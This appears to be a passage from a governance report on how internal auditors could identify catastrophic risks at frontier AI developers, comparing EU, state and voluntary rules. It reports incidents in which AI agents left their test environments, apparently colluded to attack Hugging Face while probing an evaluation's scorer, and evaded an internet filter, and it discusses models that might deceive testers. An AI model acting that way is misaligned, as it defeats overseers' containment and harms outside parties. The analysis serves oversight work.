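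These are precursor events, in which some but not all of the steps towards a catastrophe happen. Airlines investigate near-collisions for the same reason. A model reaching systems outside its test environment was also one of the three gaps the hypothetical auditor found with her independent list.

The incidents are strong evidence about the likelihood of that register entry. If each company could expect such a break-in once a century, the chance of even one at OpenAI or Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 would be about 1.5%. The two companies had five publicly known break-ins in that period. A developer that still gives the entry a likelihood score of 1 is ignoring this evidence.

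The incidents also make the earlier record less reliable. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If a company notices only half of its precursor events, noticing none in ten years is consistent with an annual chance of up to about 52%, twice the earlier limit. Everyone would notice a mass-casualty attack, but they might not notice the model's part in it.

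It is harder to settle how much the break-ins reveal about catastrophe itself. People who take them as a serious warning can point out that the agents did several things that had been mostly hypothetical. They left the area assigned to them, cooperated in large numbers without permission, and carried on for days before the developer knew. None of this required an intent to harm. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The problem also continued after repairs. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

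A sceptic can reply that nobody died, and that small accidents and disasters often have different causes. A factory can prevent most cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. The agents were in evaluations of hacking ability, and Anthropic's had been set up wrongly, a mistake that people can correct. Above all, a break-in at a software company is no evidence that a model could help a terrorist grow a virus.

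The yearly chance of a catastrophe from a break-in is roughly the number of break-ins a year multiplied by the share that lead to catastrophe. If none of five break-ins has led to one, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 45%. At five break-ins a year, a share of 1 in 100 would mean a chance of about 5% a year, and a share of 1 in 100,000 would mean 0.005%. Assessors can therefore take the number of break-ins from the incident record, but must estimate the share almost entirely by judgement.

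I find the warning more persuasive for catastrophes in which a model gets out of its developer's control, because the break-ins defeated some of the actual defences against them. For biological weapons, the sceptic is mostly right. There, the incidents show only that developers can be wrong about how well their safeguards work, which is a reason to widen the range of any estimate that depends on those safeguards.

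Paying too much attention to the break-ins could lead assessors to neglect other risks. COSO lists availability bias, the tendency to think an event more likely because it has been in the news. After a summer of reports about hacking, a workshop could move every cyber entry to the top of the register and barely discuss biological risks.

An auditor can check how managers responded to the news by looking for a dated reassessment of the entry on escaped agents and of entries that depend on the same containment, such as model theft. She can also compare the company's own list of incidents with complaints from outsiders, because Hugging Face's experience suggests that the victim may notice first. A developer that had no break-in of its own should still have reopened those entries in July. The technology company similarly used the case of Dell and Sony's batteries to estimate the cost of a recall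 of its own.

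## Laws and commitments an auditor could test a frontier AI developer against

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer never reopened its risk register entry on escaped agents after the break-ins of July 2026. To report this as a finding, she needs a rule the developer broke. COSO's Principle 15, on substantial change, is a general one. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and three American states have added rules written for frontier AI developers, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Most of these texts name catastrophes that a developer has to look for, which neither the IIA nor COSO does. They are weaker on how to look for other risks and on who checks the developer's work.

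### How the European code identifies risks

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly, large-scale harm arising from what those models can do. The Act gives little detail, so independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, so a developer may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

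Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer identifies a model's systemic risks in five steps:

1. Staff list the risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on general sources such as research papers, incident databases, forecasts and expert panels, and on what they know about this model and similar ones, including near misses.
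2. They analyse each risk, for example how fast the harm would arrive and whether anyone could reverse it. They also consider its possible sources in the model's abilities, its tendencies and the way people use it.
3. They decide which of the listed risks are systemic. To count, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely.
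4. They add four risks regardless of what the earlier steps produced. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
5. They write scenarios showing how each identified risk could come about.

An auditor can ask for the dated list from step 1, the reasons for each exclusion at step 3, and the scenarios. She can also check the list against the code's catalogue of risk sources, which includes models "colluding" with other AI systems and acting without regard for the law. The experts wrote this a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI has signed the code, so an auditor there could ask what its staff wrote about collusion before July 2026.

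Steps 1 to 3 come closer to an open search than anything else in these texts, and they can pick up a risk that EU regulators did not foresee. But the filter at step 3 narrows the search, so a new kind of disaster that a model caused in Brazil might not count if it had little effect on the European market. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks that staff have already identified. An unexpected result from those tests will reach the list only if somebody takes it back to step 1.

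The code is much stricter about timing than the IIA, which requires at least one risk assessment a year. A developer must complete the whole process before putting a model on the market and repeat it when the case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. The invented developer that gave its model a web browser in March and still had not repeated its tests by September would have broken this rule on the first day, whatever its own policy said about "new models". But staff may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so an old omission can carry over, as it can under the IIA's Standard 13.2.

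### Acceptance criteria

Signatories must also state in advance how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, they define tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. A company whose model already helps trained biologists must therefore describe a more dangerous model before it has one.

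The decision must include a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a company would treat a model as dangerous if it solved 50% of a set of difficult laboratory problems, and past tests have understated such scores by up to ten percentage points. With a sensible margin, the company would act at 40%. An auditor can check how the company arrived at the ten points and whether anyone lowered the margin shortly before a release.

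The auditor still can't use the code to conclude that a company accepts too much risk, because the company chooses and justifies its own risk tiers. The company must estimate both probability and severity, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. It must also judge the overall risk from each model, but not the combined risk from all the models it sells.

### Commitment 8 and the job of assurance

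Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risk. The code sets out four roles, which correspond closely to the Three Lines Model.

| Role in the code | Who might hold it | Nearest IIA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | Governing body |
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development | Second line |
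| Assurance | Chief audit executive, head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee | Third line |

The code calls for whoever holds the assurance role to conclude whether the company's processes for systemic risk are adequate, and to report that conclusion to the board or another suitable independent body. This goes further than the IIA's Standard 9.1, which requires a chief audit executive only to understand how the organization identifies risks.

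The code is looser about who does this work. The company assigns responsibilities to an internal audit function "if available". The arrangement in the table is a safe harbour, meaning that a company that adopts it counts as having met the measure, but other arrangements may also be enough. The code has no rule on who hires the head of assurance, who sets the budget, or whether the head of assurance meets the board without executives present. A company could give the job to a sub-committee that gets all its information from the research department.

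Measure 8.2 requires a company to give these roles computing power as well as staff and money. An auditor would need computing power to rerun a safety test. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. The auditor could run such a survey herself.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission (2025) publishes the list of signatories but cautions that some names may not appear immediately, so an auditor should confirm her own company's status. At Meta, she could test risk identification only against the Act itself, unless Meta had adopted the code's method without signing.

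The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

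How well the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting called for the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Commission. If that is still true, the regulator has the same weakness as a company that never updates its risk register.

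### Three state laws from one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, so an auditor can use much the same criteria in all three states.

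SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

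An auditor can compare California's definition of a catastrophe with the one the company uses. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts deaths and grave injuries as severe harm only when they number in the thousands, so an attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall below OpenAI's threshold. Unless a company keeps a second definition for legal purposes, it could miss every event that falls between the two thresholds.

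SB 53 only partly covers unforeseen risks, because it applies to a "foreseeable and material risk". An auditor could reasonably read "foreseeable" as what a competent expert would have predicted, rather than what the company's staff predicted. On that reading, a developer that overlooked a danger described in published research has failed to identify a foreseeable risk. Since July 2026, no developer can credibly claim that the risk of agents breaking out of a test environment is unforeseeable. But the definition excludes dangers that no expert could have predicted, and new kinds of catastrophe that don't arise in one of the ways it lists.

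Nobody regularly checks a developer's work under SB 53. According to the news organization CalMatters, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach very light-touch and reliant on transparency. An auditor can test little in a vague framework, but can check whether a developer kept a specific promise, such as reassessing a model after every major change.

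### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended after passage to resemble California's frontier AI law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, and a later one at most $3 million. The new maximum for a first violation is less than half an hour of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

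New York's amended law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California has no equivalent. The New York department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to asking whether a company's audit function works. The office could use its power to specify how developers should look for risks, or it could just collect their frameworks.

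Outsiders will see little of what the office learns. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the state's public records law exempts developers' reports on the risks of using their models internally. From January 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymized information about safety incidents. An internal auditor will see her own company's reports in full, so she can check whether the risks in them are also in the register.

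### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, follows the same template as the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers the new duties. Developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure*.

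According to Cooley (2026), earlier rules required companies to describe how they handle AI risk, while Illinois also requires proof that their approach works in practice. That proof is limited if the auditor tests only whether a company followed its own framework, because a company that promises less can then do better. Suppose one developer's framework promises a new risk assessment whenever a model gains a new tool. The auditor finds 14 such changes in the past year and assessments for 13 of them, so the developer broke its promise once. A second developer also made 14 such changes and assessed none of them, but it broke no promise because its framework never mentioned tools.

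An auditor can test whether the company's framework itself meets the law's requirements. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, the framework must address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. An auditor could argue that a framework with no rule on new tools does not adequately address risk assessment. The company's lawyers would probably reply that the law lets the company choose its method, and the first few audits will show whether auditors are willing to dispute that.

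### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of control:

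- Internal controls monitor what its models can do, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

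The accord does not require companies to identify risks. Its list of areas is open-ended, since "like" introduces examples, but a company that monitors only those three areas and hacking still complies. The fourth layer is the most useful to an auditor because it gives the checkers direct access to the board, which the three state laws do not clearly do.

The second layer is a problem under the IIA's standards, which separate checking controls from making sure the company repairs them. A team that does both may end up judging its own repairs. A company could meet both texts by giving the second layer to its central risk team and having internal audit examine that team.

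The accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her question is fair because two evaluators could use different tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The accord gives a board no way to choose between them.

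### The internal audit clause in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. To meet the standard, companies must assess their AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. They must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves, and in that respect the standard is broader than COSO. It doesn't specify any catastrophes that companies must assess, and each company decides which risks matter.

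Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors check whether the AI management system meets the company's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether it works in practice. They must be objective and impartial, and they report the results to the relevant managers.

This is "internal audit" in the loose sense that Schuett distinguishes from the corporate governance function. An engineer from another department could carry out the audit, and the clause does not require the results to go to the board. A company can therefore hold the certificate without having an internal audit function as the IIA defines it. An auditor in such a function can still rely on the certification work, but Standard 9.5 requires her to document why. She would want to know whether the engineer tested the list of risks or only confirmed that the company had one.

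### What outside ratings have found

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, compared eight developers against the European code's measures on release decisions and responsibilities. It used the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between April and September 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the comparison no longer describes its current rules.

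In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored companies' published frameworks partly on how they identified risks. It assessed the search for unknown risks separately from the coverage of known ones. No company scored above 35% overall, and most had no systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

Both organizations want tougher rules, and both mainly rate what companies publish. A developer may test for far more than its framework mentions, or do less than it promises. The low marks for unknown risks are still believable, because companies have no obvious reason to hide a good method for finding them.

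The reports on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 are better evidence about practice, although they concern one company and one incident. OpenAI's framework already covered dangerous cyber abilities, so a rater looking for that category would have found it. But OpenAI had failed to prevent a more specific event, in which agents under test worked together and attacked an outside company. A rating based on categories can't show whether a developer has thought of the events within them.

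### The AI rules beside the IIA and COSO

| Text | Force | Catastrophic risks it names | Search for unforeseen risks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA standards (2024) | Binding on internal auditors | None | Auditors look for risks in each activity they review; a process for emerging risks is optional | A function independent of management that reports to the board |
| COSO framework (2017) | Voluntary | None | Managers look for new and emerging risks to their objectives | The board oversees; internal audit may use COSO as criteria |
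| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Structured search, limited to systemic risks | A party that gives the board assurance; the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Law | Weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes by models, loss of control | Foreseeable risks of the listed kinds | The state, mostly after the fact |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | An office of the financial regulator; the attorney general |
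| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | A yearly independent auditor; the state |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; hacking by models | No requirement | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | None | Assessments at intervals and after significant change | Impartial internal auditors who report to managers; a certifier |

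The named risks are the clearest advance over COSO. Under COSO, an auditor at a company with purely commercial objectives has no grounds for saying the company should worry about mass casualties. California law now gives her those grounds, and it measures the harm in deaths, even if nobody ever traces them to the company. A finance director can't remove biological weapons from the list just because they have never cost the company money.

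The IIA's standards are much stronger on independence than the Illinois law or the European code, because they make the chief audit executive answer to the board. Illinois requires an independent auditor, but the developer hires that auditor. The European code strictly defines an independent outside evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it has nothing comparable for the person who gives the board assurance from inside.

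The first of the three gaps that the invented auditor found with her independent list involved a model on sale that gained new tools. This breaches the European code if the tools materially changed what the model could do. In the three states, whether it is a breach depends partly on whether the change was large enough to count as a substantial modification. The second gap involved a model under test that reached outside systems. This falls within the risks named in Europe and the three states, and the accord commits companies to preventing it.

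The third risk was that a contractor might leak test material on dangerous biology. Every list of named risks in the table includes biological weapons, but the European and state rules concern harm from a model, and this harm would come from the company's own test files. None of the AI texts clearly requires the company to identify this risk. The auditor found it only because she made an independent list of risks, which the IIA does not require.

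## Whether internal audit could work at a frontier AI developer

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether frontier AI developers employ anyone who could draw up an independent list of risks. From public information up to 2024, Schuett concluded that these developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a risk committee of the board. He cautioned that a company might have one of these without disclosing it, or might call it something else. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, which does have internal auditors, but it is unclear whether they examine the AI laboratory's worst risks.

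Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), and listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes it as the first publicly traded frontier AI company, a label that leaves out Alphabet and Meta, where AI is one business among several. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Press reports on the prospectus mostly cover who controls the votes and do not establish whether Anthropic has an internal audit function.

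A stock exchange listing doesn't ensure that internal audit covers catastrophic risk. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 and then withdrew it. US law requires executives of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and a new audit function often starts with that work. A developer could therefore hire a chief audit executive and twenty auditors who spend the whole year on financial reporting. A director can find out whether internal audit covers catastrophic risk by asking how many days of this year's audit plan go to it.

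The listing did produce one document that an auditor could use at once, Anthropic's prospectus. It has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They include models that act in unintended or autonomous ways, and a catastrophe so costly that Anthropic might be unable to insure against it. An auditor could check that every catastrophic risk in the prospectus also has an entry and an owner in the risk register. If one doesn't, the company has warned investors about a risk that nobody inside manages. A full match would be much weaker evidence that the register is complete, because the same people may have supplied both lists.

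### Schuett's argument

Schuett's case for an internal audit function has six steps:

1. Frontier models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and developers discover some of them long after release.
2. Developers struggle to prevent harm from a model once it is out. Users get around its safeguards, other groups often reproduce a popular model within a year or two, and thieves may copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
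3. Methods for assessing these risks are much less developed than those in nuclear power or aviation, so some of them will turn out to be flawed.
4. Directors who are not executives work part-time and depend on executives for information.
5. Nobody at the developers has the job of telling the board how far to trust that information.
6. Internal auditors could do that job because they are independent of the executives.

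The steps about the technology are fairly secure. Schuett acknowledges that some researchers doubt that new abilities appear suddenly, but his argument requires only that developers sometimes fail to predict them. To support the fourth step, he cites the OpenAI board's firing of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them, and several had to resign after staff and the public objected. Schuett admits that it is hard to say what an internal audit function would have changed.

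The fifth step is weaker than it was in 2024, at least at Anthropic. Still, directors on a safety committee also work part-time and read what executives send them. The argument depends mostly on the sixth step. Independence removes one reason for overlooking a flaw, but it doesn't give anyone the ability to see it.

Schuett is specific about what auditors would look for. He describes four ways in which a developer's own model tests could mislead its board.

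| Why a test result may mislead | What Schuett suggests auditors do |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the ability | Examine how the company chooses its tests, and learn from industry bodies what other developers test |
| The laboratory result may not hold in real use | Predict later test results from earlier ones |
| The people who build the model also test it | Oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased readings |
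| The tests cover only behaviour, which a model might change if it detected a test | Test the model for deception, if the auditors have the skill |

The first of these is the closest to an audit of risk identification, and an auditor needs no special training to start on it. Overseeing discussions of results is more awkward, because an auditor who argues about how to interpret a biology test can't later give independent assurance on that interpretation. She would do better to observe and leave the arguing to the second line.

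He also wants internal audit to be a contact point for whistleblowers, although he concedes this is not one of its usual roles. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is trying to gain power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An auditor could take her concern to the board without sending confidential material outside the company. Auditors would also hear about risks that never reach the risk register, which would help with risk identification.

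Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, that senior managers may capture them, and that the benefits depend on auditors who can recognize bad practice. He points out that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay might also suit the company, because Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives his argument little support, because investors were reacting to a visible mistake, and they would not see a small chance of catastrophe before the catastrophe happened. A better defence of the friction is that an audit function that never delayed anything would probably have no effect on safety.

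He thinks developers should address these limits rather than forgo internal audit because of them. He doesn't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and thinks regulators may eventually have to require internal audit. He also notes that the first developer to set up an internal audit function would gain good publicity. That could encourage adoption, but a company that wants the publicity may care more about having auditors than about what they find.

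### What the auditors would cover

Schuett left open how a developer should organize the work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) take up that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, written for Arcadia Impact, a British organization that runs an AI governance programme. They start by dividing scope into three layers.

| Layer | Typical question | How fast findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
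|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the company's tests find dangerous cyber abilities before release? | Quickly | High |
| System | Would monitoring catch a customer who misuses the model, and could staff contain the damage? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people decide on the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

An audit of the model examines the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists, and its findings become outdated as people invent new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap, since auditors mostly interview people and read documents, but the documents may not reflect what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet its staff had left a known software flaw unpatched. Their comparison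 supports combining audits of the three layers, because each can reveal failures that the others miss, but they don't tell every developer to audit all three from the start.

To choose particular audits, they trace a risk through the company. For the risk that an outsider uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, their sample list has five things to audit, each a point where the company could stop the attack: the tests that detect the ability, the filters that block dangerous answers, the monitoring of customers, the response to an incident, and the decision to release. Their sample plan gives 100 days each to the tests and the filters and 80 days to incident response. The total of 280 days is a little more than one auditor's working year, so a small team could cover several such risks.

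Like an assurance map, this method covers only risks already on the list, and the sample plan includes no audit of risk identification itself. A chief audit executive who adopted the plan would need to add one, perhaps allowing 60 days to compile an independent list of risks and compare it with the register.

One of the sample findings shows how an audit of controls can still help. In it, the company has deleted records of suspicious conversations under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer.

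### Who would do the work

A developer could employ all its auditors, outsource the work entirely, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues describe the tradeoffs. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm brings experience and can start quickly, but it needs access to sensitive material and may also want to sell the company consulting services. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced function and brought most of it in-house between 2018 and 2024.

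Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. This is sensible, especially for a young company, because no one person has to be both an experienced auditor and a virologist. The chief audit executive still needs to know which specialists to hire and when to doubt them.

Competence is probably the hardest practical problem. Schuett thinks that few people understand both AI and internal audit, and he suggests a mix of training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in audit. For example, a safety team might report that a model is safe to release because it solved 31% of a set of virology problems, while experts solve 40%. An auditor with no biology training could ask when the team chose 40% as the limit, how many attempts it gave the model, whether it tested the version that customers will get, and whether anybody disagreed. Those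 questions would catch a good deal of bad practice, but only a specialist could judge whether the problems test the step that actually stops people from making a weapon.

The developer's own researchers are the obvious specialists to use, but the IIA presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. In most companies, a person's knowledge of a department is still mostly current after a year away. However, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a researcher who waits a year will return to tests designed for models three generations newer than the ones she worked on. A developer could shorten the wait by swapping specialists with another developer, although competition law and trade secrets would make that difficult. Hiring from universities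 and government laboratories is easier.

Schuett also suggests that AI could help auditors. A model could read all of the year's incident reports, for instance, where a person would read a sample. But if the model is the company's own, the auditor would be relying on the product she is auditing, and she should at least check a random sample of its answers by hand.

### An annual audit and a new model every 110 days

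Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often auditors revise their plan from how often they audit a given area. Revising the plan takes few resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. They consider an annual plan with regular updates, for example each quarter, the minimum for a frontier developer. They cite how quickly one threat changed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. An auditor who fixed her plan in July would have ranked that risk too low for the rest of the year.

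Auditing an area more often is expensive, and there are four options.

| Option | Main drawback | Where Gomez and colleagues would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Findings go out of date between audits | Governance and stable systems |
| Every quarter or half-year | Takes a lot of staff time on both sides | The highest-risk areas, or after a serious incident |
| Unscheduled review, in six to eight weeks | Gives only limited assurance | A sudden change that the plan did not foresee |
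| Continuous, with automated checks | Needs investment, and somebody must check the checks | Systems such as logging and access control |

At one release every 110 days, a company puts out about 3.3 models a year. An annual audit is six months old on average when someone relies on it, so one or two newer models have usually come out since. The pace hasn't slowed. Anthropic's Opus line alone reached versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 during 2026. Some may be small updates, so counting versions may exaggerate the change, but an auditor can't know which ones are small without examining them.

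Even the unscheduled review takes up roughly 40% to 50% of the time between two releases. To report before the release, auditors would have to start before the company had finished the model. They would accomplish more by auditing the procedure in depth once a year, then checking a few facts about every release. Two auditors could check in a few days whether the team tested the final version, whether the filters were on, and whether somebody with the authority accepted the remaining risk. They should not have to approve the release, though, because a function that approves releases becomes one of the controls it is supposed to audit.

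The organization changes as well as the models. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. By September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so at least three-quarters of them joined after the earlier count. An auditor who interviewed people about safety culture in 2025 would have met few of the current staff. Her conclusions about whether staff feel able to report a concern may no longer hold, even though culture usually changes slowly.

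Frequent audits mainly take time from the people being audited. If each review takes five days from each of 20 safety researchers, four reviews a year take 400 days, nearly the full-time work of two researchers, which would otherwise go to testing models. Collecting evidence automatically, such as with a system that saves every test result with its date and model version, would reduce that time and make the results harder to change later.

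### What the auditors may see

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, that could include model weights, and each additional person with access to them is someone a spy could bribe or hack. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types. Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes, is the least sensitive, and they see a clear case for giving auditors all of it. Procedural information describes how controls should work. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether controls work as intended. Technical information includes weights, logs and test results.

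If auditors get only policies and procedures, they can judge only how a control looks on paper. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures. For the most sensitive material, they recommend compromises such as clean rooms (secure facilities from which auditors can't remove data), tiered access, and sessions that the company limits and monitors. If even these are impossible, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

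The conflict between audit access and security is smaller than it sounds, because auditors can answer most of their questions without the weights. To check whether the model on sale is the one that the safety team tested, an auditor can ask engineers to compute a short code, called a hash, from each model's file. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, and she doesn't need to open either. She can also read the access records to find out who may copy the weights. Testing the model's behaviour may require more access, because a weak test on a heavily filtered version may miss abilities that a determined attacker would find.

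Outside evaluators have worked with restricted access for some time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mostly on the company's written answers, interviews and responses to a list of assumptions, and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

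That arrangement creates a problem for an internal auditor who wants to rely on an outside evaluator, as Standard 9.5 allows if she documents her reasons. If METR bases its opinion on what Anthropic's researchers wrote, and the auditor bases hers on METR's, the board will seem to have two independent opinions, but both will rest on the same answers. To avoid this, the auditor can compare the written answers with the logs, incident records and staff accounts that METR didn't see, while METR judges whether the reasoning holds if the answers are true.

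Outside evaluators also leave parts of the company unexamined. Gomez and colleagues report little evidence that outside assurance covers a developer's governance as a whole or its internal use of powerful models before release. The gap may narrow, because Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that commitment but making any wider slowdown in development depend on the rest of the industry. An embedded evaluator would have some of an insider's knowledge but would be easier to influence than a visiting evaluator, because she would depend on the company every day for access and working relationships.

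### Independence when the founders hold the votes

Executives are most likely to capture auditors in a company where the same few people run the business and choose its directors. Standard 7.1 of the IIA's 2024 edition is meant to prevent capture by requiring the chief audit executive to confirm to the board at least once a year that the audit function is independent, and to report anything that may have impaired its independence. The IIA expects private meetings with directors for the same reason.

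Anthropic is a useful test because its structure is now public. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote in that company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and removes a majority of the board, and its trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. The Standard reports that she also sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption for controlled companies.

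A meeting with the chair would therefore still be a meeting with management. The chief audit executive would need to report to a committee of outside directors, and US securities rules already require an independent audit committee, even at a controlled company. She would also need a reporting line to the safety and risk committee for catastrophic risk. Otherwise she may report only to the directors who oversee the accounts, and the directors who oversee safety may hear only from executives.

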